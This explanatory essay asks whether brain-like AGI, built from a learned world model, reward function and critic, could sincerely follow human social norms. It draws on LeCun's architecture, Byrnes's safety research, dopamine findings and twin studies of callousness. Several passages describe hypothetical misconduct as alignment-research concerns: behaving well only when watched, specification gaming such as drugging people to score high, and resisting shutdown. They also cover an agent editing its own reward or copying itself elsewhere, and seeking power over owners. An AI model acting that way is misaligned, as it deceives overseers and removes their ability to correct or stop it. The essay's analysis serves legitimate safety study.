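# Can brain-like AGI be made to follow human norms? Reward, critic and the unsolved problem of human social motivation

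## What brain-like AGI is and how reward and critic shape its motives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, from inventing technology to running a company, without a person setting each task. Brain-like AGI would learn and choose by algorithms similar in principle to the brain's, though it need not copy individual neurons. Researchers who study the idea usually treat those algorithms as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of the world, receives a signal that scores how things are going, and uses both to decide what to do. Someone might build a brain-like learning algorithm long before anyone understands an adult brain, just as an engineer can train an image classifier without knowing what each of its millions of trained numbers does.

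People often return lost wallets, own up to mistakes nobody else has noticed, and divide money fairly with strangers they will never meet again, even though they lose something by doing so. If the human brain is a learning machine of roughly the kind just described, it seems possible that an artificial one could be honest and fair in the same way. Whether it would be depends on where the human motive comes from and whether engineers could reproduce its source.

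A social norm is a shared rule of conduct, such as waiting in line or keeping promises, that people expect one another to follow and whose breach draws disapproval. Someone follows a norm sincerely when they keep it because they want to, and not only to avoid being caught or to gain something else. Strategic compliance means keeping it purely as a means, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheated customers stop coming. The two look the same as long as following the norm serves the person's other goals. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to a design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, Steven Byrnes gives the example of sociopaths, who may act kindly to win a person's trust and then betray that person once circumstances change. An AGI with only strategic motives could do the same, and good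 behavior under supervision would not reveal which kind of motive it had. Most human cases are surely mixed, but the distinction matters because only a sincere motive gives any reason to expect good conduct from an agent that no longer needs anyone's approval.

### The parts of the design

Brain-like AGI has four main parts. The world model learns to represent the situation and predict what will happen next. The actor proposes actions or plans. The reward function is a fixed rule that scores what is happening now as good or bad for the agent. In people, innate drives such as hunger and the aversion to pain play this role. The critic, also called the value function, learns to predict future reward, and its predictions make plans and thoughts seem good or bad.

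*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes the reward function of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, as a check for checkmate that returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. AlphaZero learns to protect the king and control the center, though the reward function mentions neither. Its critic allows it to rate a mid-game position as promising when the only reward is still forty moves away.

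The best-known blueprint for a general agent of this type comes from LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he wrote it. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, reverses the sign: his agent tries to keep down a number, the "energy", that measures its discomfort. A module called the Intrinsic Cost computes the discomfort of the present state or of an imagined one, and it plays the part of the reward function. A second module, the Trainable Critic, predicts what the Intrinsic Cost will be later. Each module is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

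C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Here s is the agent's representation of a state of the world, each ICᵢ is one innate drive, and each TCⱼ is one learned forecast or subgoal. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the task. It also adjusts perception, the world model and the actor.

To plan, the agent first estimates the current state. The actor then proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would result, and the cost module adds up C over those states. The actor revises the sequence until the total is low, carries out the first action or the first few, and starts again. This is slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with. LeCun therefore adds a policy module, which trains on the results of careful planning until it can produce similar actions without planning. An agent could acquire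 honest habits this way, much as a person who has often worked out that lying ends badly may stop considering it. The habits would depend on what the costs were when the agent did its planning.

LeCun insists that the Intrinsic Cost be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, since otherwise the agent's behavior might drift or collapse. This is in some tension with the configurator's role, because if the configurator can change the weight uᵢ on an innate drive, the drive's influence can vary even though its content stays fixed. The configurator could then weaken a built-in aversion to hurting people by lowering its weight. How the configurator comes to set the weights is therefore important, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months before the paper, listed the configurator's construction and training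 among the parts still to be defined.

LeCun's paper suggests some social drives for the Intrinsic Cost, such as a liking for human company, but describes them only briefly. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains more fully where norms enter. In its account, the Intrinsic Cost models basic needs like pain and hunger, while changes in the critic model the influence of culture, norms and other people. The agent therefore learns to care about norms, which seems true of people too. But the critic's main job is to forecast the Intrinsic Cost, so it can take up a norm only if keeping or breaking that norm affects the innate drives. LeCun also mentions another route, in which the agent watches experts, infers the objective they seem to pursue, and makes it part of its critic. He does not explain why an objective acquired by imitation would not be overridden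 by forecasts of the agent's own discomfort.

Byrnes arrives at nearly the same architecture from the side of neuroscience. Byrnes (2025), in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, combines large-scale learning algorithms with specific evolved reflexes, and divides the brain accordingly. The Learning Subsystem comprises the parts that learn within a lifetime, among them the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and Byrnes puts it at more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs innate rules, and it sends the Learning Subsystem the signals that train it. All human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function on this view. (Whether the cortex really starts out as blank as this picture requires is a matter of dispute.)

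| Part | LeCun's module | Place in Byrnes's division |
|---|---|---|
| World model | World model | Learning Subsystem, chiefly the cortex |
| Actor | Actor | Learning Subsystem, chiefly the cortex |
| Reward function | Intrinsic Cost, with the sign reversed | Steering Subsystem: hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Critic | Trainable Critic | Learning Subsystem, chiefly the striatum |
| Task control | Configurator | No separate part |

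The match is not perfect. LeCun compares the Intrinsic Cost to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe with a large role in fear, whereas Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem. The difference matters because an engineer who wanted to copy the human reward function would have to know which tissue contains it. Byrnes also thinks the boundary between reward and critic is blurrier in the brain than in textbook algorithms. In his model, the striatum estimates how good a thought is, and the Steering Subsystem sometimes uses that estimate and sometimes replaces it with its own.

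Cell atlases, which sort the neurons of the whole mouse brain by the genes they express, provide some anatomical support for the division. Chen and Macosko report that the hypothalamus, the brainstem and nearby deep structures have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex and cerebellum consist of enormous numbers of neurons of relatively few types. They interpret this as evidence that a learning system grows by repeating a general-purpose module, while a steering system grows by adding specialized circuits, one for each drive or reflex. Their interpretation is plausible, and it explains why a small region might need so many kinds of cell. However, it is not independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, and cell types alone cannot establish what the cells compute.

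### How the critic learns

The usual rule for training a critic is temporal difference learning. Whenever the agent passes from one state to the next, it computes an error:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

In this formula r is the reward received on the way, V is the critic's estimate of future reward, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The critic then adjusts its estimate for the earlier state by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

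V(now) ← V(now) + α × error

A positive error means that things turned out better than the critic had predicted, so the estimate rises. In LeCun's basic case, which is simpler, the critic retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and reduces the squared difference between that cost and its prediction. He also allows for discounted sums of future costs. His lecture slides, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022), describe the trainable cost as "equivalent to a critic in RL" (reinforcement learning). Byrnes proposes a brain circuit that would do a related job. His *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* starts with a circuit that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second ahead, and closes it into a loop so that it can predict over minutes.

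Suppose an agent plans to help someone, helps, and then receives praise, which its reward function scores as 1. The episode ends with the praise. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let the critic's estimates for the two states, "plan to help" and "help given", start at zero. In each round, the critic updates "plan to help" first.

| Round | Error at "plan to help" | New value of "plan to help" | Error at "help given" | New value of "help given" |
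|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

In the first round, only the state just before the praise gains value. From the second round on, part of that value passes back to the plan, even though the agent is never rewarded while planning. With more rounds, the estimated value of the state approaches 1 and that of the plan approaches 0.9. An agent that chooses plans by their estimated value will now be drawn to the thought of helping before anyone is there to praise it.

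But the critic assigns value to whatever state regularly comes before the praise, whether or not that state is helping, and people praise what they can see. If praise followed whenever the agent seemed to help, then after three rounds "seeming to help" would have a value of 0.875 and "plan to seem helpful" 0.45. As long as the agent seems to help exactly when it does help, the critic gets no evidence that distinguishes the two. Once the agent meets cases where only one of the two occurs, the rule gives the higher value to seeming to help.

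The same rule can also reverse what the agent has learned. Suppose the praise stops after the third round but the agent keeps helping. The value of "help given" halves each round, falling from 0.875 to about 0.11 after three unpraised rounds. The value of "plan to help" first rises to about 0.62, because it is still catching up with the earlier rounds, then falls to about 0.35 after the third unpraised round. For a while the agent would look sincere, since it would help without getting anything for it, but its motive would be a forecast of praise that experience had not yet corrected. If its critic could tell watched occasions from unwatched ones, it would learn separate values for the two, and the agent would go on helping only when watched. If people keep norms for years in private, then either their critics correct themselves very slowly, or something in the human reward function continues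 to reward the conduct when nobody is there to praise it.

### Reward and what the agent wants

Such an agent comes to want some learned concept that its critic has marked as good. The reward function scores events as they happen, and those scores train the critic. When the agent deliberates, the critic evaluates each plan as the agent's world model represents it. That learned concept can therefore differ a lot from both reward itself and whatever the reward function was written to promote.

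Byrnes often uses the example of a Swedish layer cake. Evolution gave people a liking for sweet tastes but no concept of cake. When someone eats a slice, the taste triggers reward, and the critic attaches value to the thought active at the time, which is the thought of eating this particular cake. Afterwards the person wants that specific cake and will drop hints about it before a birthday. Before the first slice they could not have wanted it, however much they would have enjoyed it, because the concept was not yet in their world model. The agent therefore cannot desire things it has never conceived of, even if they would bring very high reward.

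Credit can also go to the wrong thought, because the process credits whichever thought is active. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes a date on which she mistook a flutter in her stomach for love, then learned later that evening that she was coming down with flu. An agent may also know of an enormous reward and not pursue it. Most people understand that heroin would feel extremely good, but they avoid it because their critics, trained on a life without the drug, rate the prospect of addiction as terrible. An agent may even take steps to avoid a reward that would change what it wants.

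The line between sincere and strategic conduct is less sharp inside the machine than it looked from outside. Byrnes doubts that the brain keeps means and ends separate. Someone with a new phone takes it out to read the news, and some months later takes it out with no further purpose, because the act itself has acquired value. Honesty that began as good policy could likewise become something a person simply prefers, and this is presumably part of how children become honest. The arithmetic above gives reason for caution, since a preference acquired this way can still change when the payoffs change.

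Knowledge of norms does not motivate the agent to follow them either. The world model learns by prediction, and it can represent what people regard as fair in as much detail as the data allow without the agent caring about fairness. Byrnes observes that if MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, had a reward function that always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and would not begin to pursue justice. Some reward has to make the agent value fairness. Large language models acquire their behavior differently. Developers first train them on a vast body of human text, then usually adjust them with a reward model fitted to human preference judgments. Chen and Macosko suggest that such models have a scaled-up learning subsystem but nothing like the rich set of opposed drives that evolution put into the steering subsystem.

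### What dopamine research supports

The strongest evidence that brains use something like the temporal difference rule comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect fruit juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light or sound that signaled the juice and hardly responded to the juice itself. If the expected juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice was due. The error term in the formula follows the same pattern. It is positive when a reward is unexpected, near zero when the reward is fully predicted, and negative when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

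Neuroscientists still argue over how much of dopamine's activity the rule explains, and at least one well-known result doesn't fit its simplest form. Rats that have learned to avoid a cue for disgustingly salty water will approach it as soon as experimenters deprive them of salt, before they taste the water again. A critic that learned only from past reward would still rate the cue as bad. Byrnes interprets this as the Steering Subsystem overruling the critic's guess, based on a separate prediction that salt is coming and a bodily signal that salt is now needed. A more important limitation for understanding norms is that the juice experiments concern the error, not the reward. They make it likely that human brains have a critic, but they don't show what the innate reward function contains about other people.

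### Who is building such systems

Engineers already combine all four parts in working agents on a small scale. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (November 2026) trains an actor on imagined sequences from a learned world model, and a critic estimates the value of what comes after each sequence ends. The discount horizon is 333 steps (γ of about 0.997), so these agents look much further ahead than the one in the example above. The reward is either a task score or an intrinsic signal that encourages exploration, and neither depends on how other people feel. Training the actor and critic doesn't change the world model. The test environments are a simulated walker, a robot kitchen and the survival game Craftax.

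Several prominent researchers want to build general intelligence from designs of this family. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, around world models. He also still publishes on them. A 2026 paper he co-wrote, cited in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026), describes a system that learns a predictive model directly from pixels. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, left Google DeepMind early in 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue reinforcement learning. In 2025, he and Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Sutton has also outlined an agent architecture in which a general learner builds its concepts, model and plans as it goes along. Neither proposal follows brain anatomy closely,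 but both rely on reward and learned value in the sense used here.

According to *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Byrnes has studied the safety of brain-like AGI since 2019, at first in his spare time and now at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit foundation in California. He does not recommend building brain-like AGI, but he thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. When pressed for a date, he says 5 to 25 years, adding that it could well be more or less. The source code of such an AGI will have a place for a reward function, and its builders will be free to put anything there. Byrnes expects the wrong reward function to produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, and he considers finding the right one an open technical problem.

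## What the human example proves

Much of the hope for brain-like AGI comes from the example of people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people follow social norms sincerely.
2. Their motives come from a brain that learns by means of an innate reward function and a critic.
3. A machine could run the same kind of algorithm.
4. Therefore some design for brain-like AGI would make it follow norms sincerely.

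The first premise can be true even if everything people call altruism somehow serves their own interests, as a follower of Thomas Hobbes might argue. Someone who returns a wallet because keeping it would feel wrong is following the norm sincerely in the sense used here, whether or not that feeling counts as self-interest. The second premise is less certain, because the dopamine evidence supports the critic but not any particular social drive.

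The argument depends mostly on its third premise, because "the same kind of algorithm" could mean a slight or a close similarity to the human brain. Psychopaths also have a reward function and a critic. Sonne and Gash's *Psychopathy to Altruism* (2018) compares them with people who go to extreme lengths to help others. It concludes that the brain's reward system shapes behavior in both groups, though emotional processing is weak in psychopaths and unusually strong in the altruists. A machine that shared only the human learning algorithm could therefore turn out like either group. For the conclusion to follow, the machine must also have whatever makes some people kind, which presumably includes the content of the innate drives and may include a human body and a human childhood. If the third premise includes all this, the argument looks sound, but the design it proves possible might be nearly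 a copy of a person.

### Why the argument is less than strong

Byrnes often uses this argument, though in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* he calls it "not a strong argument, let alone air-tight". He says making a kind human may take a human body, a human community and human speed, and he doesn't think anyone could feasibly provide all that for an AI. His more recent *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) argues that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if people can't, things will go badly whatever anyone builds. This conditional version is easier to accept, but it leaves open how human-like an AGI has to be.

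Even a sound argument would prove only that a solution exists. Birds were proof that something heavier than air could fly, and people watched them for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. In his reply to LeCun, Byrnes imagines a reader who isn't alarmed that the Intrinsic Cost is missing, since human brains show that a good one is possible. He asks this reader to suppose that biologists planned to engineer a new intelligent species and wrote a few vague sentences about how it would come to care about people. He would want all other work on the project to stop until they settled that. He worries partly that researchers could publish a recipe for callous AGI well before anyone finds one for friendly AGI.

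The human example does give some guidance about where to look. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, describes two approaches. In the first, designers choose a goal and try to make the AGI want exactly that. In the second, they work out which innate drives underlie human compassion and morality, edit them, and install the result. Nothing in nature shows that the first can work. Byrnes is more optimistic about the second, though he wants researchers to pursue both.

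Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly made an earlier case for learning from human drives in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They argued that we can reasonably predict the behavior of a "neuromorphic" AGI, one that reproduces the main computations behind human thought, by analogy with people. They also argued that such a machine might need a drive toward social contact to be intelligent as well as friendly. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that they preferred this kind of design because engineers could use existing knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the training. But it warns that even an exact emulation of someone's brain might behave less morally than the original, since its environment and abilities would be different, and that a looser imitation might also lack safeguards that an exact copy would keep.

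*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* warns that comparisons with people can lead researchers to expect too much human behavior from machine learning systems. One commenter replies that an AGI by definition thinks, which almost nothing besides humans does. This reply is somewhat persuasive for brain-like designs, but a machine can learn as people do and still have quite different goals. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) also uses animals and people as its guide to AGI, to make expectations about safety more realistic.

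If an AGI resembled people in every respect, its builders could predict its behavior by looking at how people behave. Byrnes is sure it won't. Engineers will probably copy the social drives incompletely, the AGI is unlikely to grow up in a human body, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain could hold. Its builders would then need a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and nobody has one. Extra intelligence wouldn't obviously make the AGI behave better. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and by all accounts a good person, with the physicist William Shockley, who was also brilliant but spent his later years promoting eugenics.

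Humans are a mixed model for AI. Their social instincts include spite, rage and a lust for power, and many people with ordinary instincts have taken part in slavery and genocide. Byrnes thinks that schadenfreude and compassion for friends come from separate circuits, so a designer could remove schadenfreude and strengthen compassion. However, he expects side effects and suspects that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. No person has held the power that an advanced AI might have, so we can't tell from human history whether good motives would survive it.

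### Raising an AGI in a family

Byrnes argues that raising an AGI in a loving home, a popular suggestion, would not be enough to make it kind. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with great devotion, and he says these stories often end in terrible injuries. He quotes an old blog post, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that children respond as they do to loving parents because natural selection built that response into them. Programmers would have to build it into an AGI deliberately, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to make the AGI kind unconditionally than to make it become kind in response to good parenting.

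This objection doesn't apply to Jilk and colleagues, who proposed installing human-like social drives first and then raising the AGI in a family. Byrnes guesses that this would probably work, but he doubts that the family is necessary or practical. Silicon chips operate about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its operations in parallel, a simulated brain would run 1,000 times faster than a real one and live through 20 years in about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, the conversations alone would take about 30 weeks, day and night. Copies of the AGI could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned, but a team that skipped the live conversations would still have a large advantage. Byrnes would rather let the AGI learn from videos, which it could watch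 at high speed. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that direct teaching is rare in most cultures.

A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, and Byrnes compares it to children who move to a distant city and adopt habits and beliefs that suit them better, whether their parents like it or not. He starts by assuming that long-run behavior depends on the reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on the early training environment. This fits how the critic learns, since its learned values shift when the rewards do. He qualifies this assumption because people from different cultures differ in their moral views, and severe neglect in childhood does lasting damage. An AGI might also take irreversible actions, or edit its own code to lock in its desires, before later experience could correct what it learned early on.

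Some researchers would give the AI a body as well as an upbringing. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* (2024) proposes robots with brain-inspired hardware that develop in stages within a social setting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that present AI systems have only acquired preferences, because they lack the network of evolved bodily signals that makes the values of living things persist. That may be true of systems trained on text, but it doesn't show that an artificial reward function could never make values persist without a body.

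### Psychopathy and heritability

Human families provide some evidence about how far a good upbringing can go. Some children show little empathy or remorse and have shallow emotions. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits, and they are also symptoms of psychopathy in adults. To separate genetic influences from environmental ones, researchers compare twins. Identical twins share all the genes that vary between people and fraternal twins share about half, while both kinds of pair usually grow up in one home. If r is the correlation between the twins' scores, a rough calculation divides up the differences among children like this:

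genes = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

shared environment = 2 × r fraternal − r identical

non-shared environment = 1 − r identical

The non-shared environment covers experiences that differ between twins, plus measurement error. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.65 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal twins among 6,743 British pairs aged seven. The formulas give 56% for genes, 9% for the shared environment and 35% for the non-shared environment, and the study's full statistical model gives nearly the same answer. The same researchers studied 598 American pairs from poorer neighborhoods. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used 8,958 pairs from the British cohort, assessed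 between the ages of 7 and 16.

| Study | What differed among the children | Genes | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlinson and colleagues, US | Callousness at ages 6–11 | 51% | 49% |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, UK | Callousness at age 7 | 59% | 34% |
| Takahashi and colleagues, UK | Baseline level of callousness | 76.5% | 21.7% |
| Takahashi and colleagues, UK | Change between ages 7 and 16 | 43.6% | 43.2% |

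Growing up in the same family seems to make children hardly more alike in callousness, but that doesn't mean parents don't matter. According to *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*, some researchers took early twin results to suggest that treatments aimed at parenting would work less well for callous children. Tomlinson and colleagues note that these children do benefit from parent training, although it doesn't bring their behavior into the normal range.

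Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more cleanly, because each comes from a different family. According to Takahashi and colleagues' summary of these studies, children of antisocial biological parents have a higher risk of callous traits even when they are adopted at or soon after birth, but warm, consistent adoptive parents reduce that risk. We would expect this pattern if upbringing works on innate drives without replacing them. Upbringing can probably do harm as well. In both of Tomlinson and colleagues' samples, non-shared experience accounted for more of the variation among anxious children, which fits the theory that some children become callous in response to abuse or other adversity. The researchers had no measure of trauma, so they couldn't test this directly. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* found that adult twins'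 memories of bad parenting were associated with three of the four facets of psychopathy: manipulativeness, an erratic lifestyle and antisocial tendencies. However, memories of childhood are a weak measure of what parents actually did.

Heritability measures how much genes explain the differences within a particular population, not how much of any one child's kindness is innate. Differences between populations may have other causes. Sonne and Gash cite a study of six cultures in which 100% of the children observed in Kenya behaved altruistically, against 8% in the United States. Those figures must depend on what the observers counted as altruism, since nearly all children help someone sometimes, but the gap suggests that culture matters a great deal. Much of the twin evidence also comes from one British cohort and from mothers' ratings. An often-quoted early result from that cohort put heritability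 at 81% for antisocial behavior with callous traits and 30% for antisocial behavior without them, but the confidence intervals, reproduced in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, are so wide that they overlap.

DNA studies have had trouble finding the genes. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) estimated heritability from common DNA variants in 2,930 unrelated children and found it was close to zero. Yet twin analysis of the same cohort gave a high figure, and the DNA method worked for other traits, such as cognitive ability. The method misses rare variants and interactions between genes, which could explain the discrepancy, or twin studies may overestimate heritability. A more serious problem for AGI design is that none of these studies shows where in the brain the inherited difference lies. It may well lie in the innate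 social drives, but a difference in how children learn could produce similar numbers.

### The dispute over evolution

If kindness depends on innate drives, evolution has already built it into at least some people, as AGI designers hope to do with their systems, but whether evolution achieved any particular goal is disputed. Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of a person's genes that reach later generations, including through relatives. Hardly anyone wants this. People want sex, and when contraception became available they used it to have sex without having children. On the usual interpretation, selection for one goal produced creatures with other goals, and engineers who train an AGI should expect something similar.

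*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* offers a counterexample. People seek status by whatever standards their culture sets, through decades-long careers that had no equivalent when the human brain evolved. After heavy criticism, the post's author called it badly written and narrowed the claim. The example casts doubt on the idea that evolution can only make people like things close to the senses, such as sugar. It doesn't show that alignment is easy, and evolution did not align people to genetic fitness. Men who find a woman attractive usually still do after learning that she is infertile, so their desire seems to follow her appearance. Nobody can list the sights and sounds that would define status in the same way, and people pursue it even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

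One critic objects that "status" may just be a name for whatever people ended up wanting. With different genes, they would have wanted something else and called that status. Another grants that people plan for status over many years, but sees no sign that evolution gave them a single goal that anyone could have specified beforehand. Byrnes replies that the desire starts with other people's reactions in person and spreads to similar situations, through a mechanism he has proposed for approval. He thinks this works for certain social concepts but couldn't work for an arbitrary one like genetic fitness. The critics seem right that evolution never specified status as a goal. But their objections don't refute his narrower claim that the mechanism works for certain social concepts. That claim is encouraging for norms, which, like status, vary from place to place and have no fixed appearance.

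*Scheming AIs* (2023) lists reasons to be wary of any analogy between evolution and AI training. One is that evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values, so selection never acts on the values directly. Brain-like AGI would resemble evolution in this respect, because programmers would write the reward function and the AGI would learn its values from it. The programmers could inspect the result and try again much faster than evolution can. But they would also need the AGI to want something they had chosen in advance, and evolution never made humans want genetic fitness.

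## Why simple social rewards go wrong

The most obvious way to give an AGI good social motives is to write them into its reward function. LeCun's paper briefly suggests an agent that would find human company, praise and people's joy rewarding, and human pain unpleasant. The paper doesn't explain how a program would detect any of these things. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes guesses at the missing steps and invites LeCun to correct him.

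In Byrnes's version, the builders record video and sound while the robot flails around, then pay people online to score each frame on five questions. Is the robot interacting with people? Are people nearby feeling joy? Is it in human company? Is someone praising it? Is someone in pain? The builders combine the five scores into a weighted sum and train a neural network, the classifier, to predict that sum for any frame. Because LeCun wants the Intrinsic Cost to be immutable, they freeze the classifier before installing it there with the sign reversed, so that a high score means low discomfort.

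Byrnes doesn't specify the weights. Suppose each question has a scale from 0 to 10, the four good items have a weight of +0.2, and pain has a weight of −0.2:

score = 0.2 × (interaction + joy + company + praise) − 0.2 × pain

| Scene | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary afternoon | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4.6 |
| People strapped down, drugged and grateful | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

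The second scene is Byrnes's example. The robot has strapped people into beds and put them on a drip of morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The scene scores 8.0, the highest the formula can produce, so no act of kindness could score higher. Different weights wouldn't help, because the scene gets the best possible mark on every question. If the builders added a sixth question about whether anyone is tied up, the agent would be drawn to whatever scene scores best on all six.

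An agent with this reward might never buy any heroin, for the same reason that most people don't. Byrnes uses the scene as one example of countless cases in which a high score doesn't match what the designers intended, and he guesses that some failure of this kind is likely. One reader objected that, on certain theories of welfare, the drugged people would be better off than most people are now. Byrnes replied that even someone who held such a theory would have no strong reason to switch the agent on, because it might well end up pursuing something else entirely.

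### Two failures of generalization

A neural network is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. Inputs that don't are called out-of-distribution, and this design needs two separate networks to handle them well.

The classifier learned from recordings of a clumsy early robot, but the finished agent will see things no human rater ever scored. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys watching films of happy people because the classifier can't tell them from real happy people. The agent starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures raise the score far higher than any real face does. It then wants to watch those textures on a loop and has a reason to stop anyone from turning them off.

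The critic has a similar problem, because it learned from costs the agent has already experienced but has to estimate the cost of plans the agent has never tried. If the agent can invent new technology, some of those plans would change the world in unprecedented ways. The real Intrinsic Cost corrects the critic only after the agent carries out a plan, which is too late if the agent has copied itself onto computers elsewhere or rewritten its own reward function. Byrnes points out in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026) that in most designs, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no influence on the agent's motivation. An agent that had never been near a person in pain might delete its aversion to human pain before that aversion had ever affected it.

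The agent's own planning makes both problems worse, because it searches for the inputs on which the networks are wrong. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the critic's rating of each is off by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A plan picked at random is rated correctly on average, but the highest-rated plan is overrated by about 3.2 points on average, because the agent picked it for its rating. An error of that size would make the ordinary afternoon look like a 7.8. With a million plans, the average error is about 4.9 points, so a better planner finds bigger mistakes. Real errors are probably largest for plans unlike anything the agent has tried, which gives those plans an advantage.

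Computer scientists call an input adversarial when someone has designed it to fool a network. Here the agent's own search for plans produces an input that fools the network, although the agent isn't trying to fool itself and would think it had found a brilliant plan. Byrnes cites a similar result from a 2015 experiment in which researchers searched for pictures that maximized an image classifier's output. The pictures were bizarre, and they looked like static unless neighboring pixels were required to be similar.

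Specification gaming, or outer misalignment, occurs when a reward function gives high scores to behavior its designer didn't want. Goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, occurs when the agent's learned values depart from the reward function. In theory the two errors could cancel out, but nobody has given a reason to expect that here. One possible remedy is to penalize plans that are unlike the agent's past experience. Byrnes thinks this idea may have some merit, but the penalty would also discourage invention, and he expects that developers disappointed by an unimaginative agent would keep lowering it.

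### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's paper also lists hunger, pain and curiosity as likely parts of the Intrinsic Cost. Each could give an agent a reason to want power over people. A robot that feels hungry when its battery runs low may realize that its owners might decide not to recharge it. It could charm them into doing so or, preferably, arrange to reach a charger without asking. A robot that dislikes pain has reason to make sure nobody can hurt it, and a curious one has reason to get away from owners who give it nothing interesting to do.

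These are examples of instrumental convergence, in which very different goals tend to make the same means useful, such as power, resources and staying switched on. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known example, a robot can't fetch the coffee when it's dead. Removing the three drives wouldn't solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same incentives.

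People have these drives too, and many are excellent colleagues, but they also have innate drives toward friendship and kindness. Byrnes doubts that treating an AGI well or raising it in a loving home could replace those innate drives. The design therefore depends on its social term outweighing the others. Even in humans, whose social drives do work, selfish drives still outweigh social ones fairly often.

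### Rewards that users can correct

If no fixed formula is good enough, the builders could let users correct the reward over time. Silver and Sutton (2025) propose such a scheme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human ratings of an agent's actions limit what it can learn, because raters won't reward a strategy whose value they don't see. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are based on measured consequences such as resting heart rate, exam results or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

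In their sketch, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward, which the agent tries to maximize. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports train the network to choose and combine signals in ways that increase the user's satisfaction.

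Silver and Sutton think this arrangement has safety benefits. If an agent assigned to make paperclips started to turn everything into paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward function could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. An agent that learns from experience could also notice that it was upsetting people and adjust. Trials in the physical world take time, which may slow self-improvement. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that autonomous agents leave people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret, and they say the scheme offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

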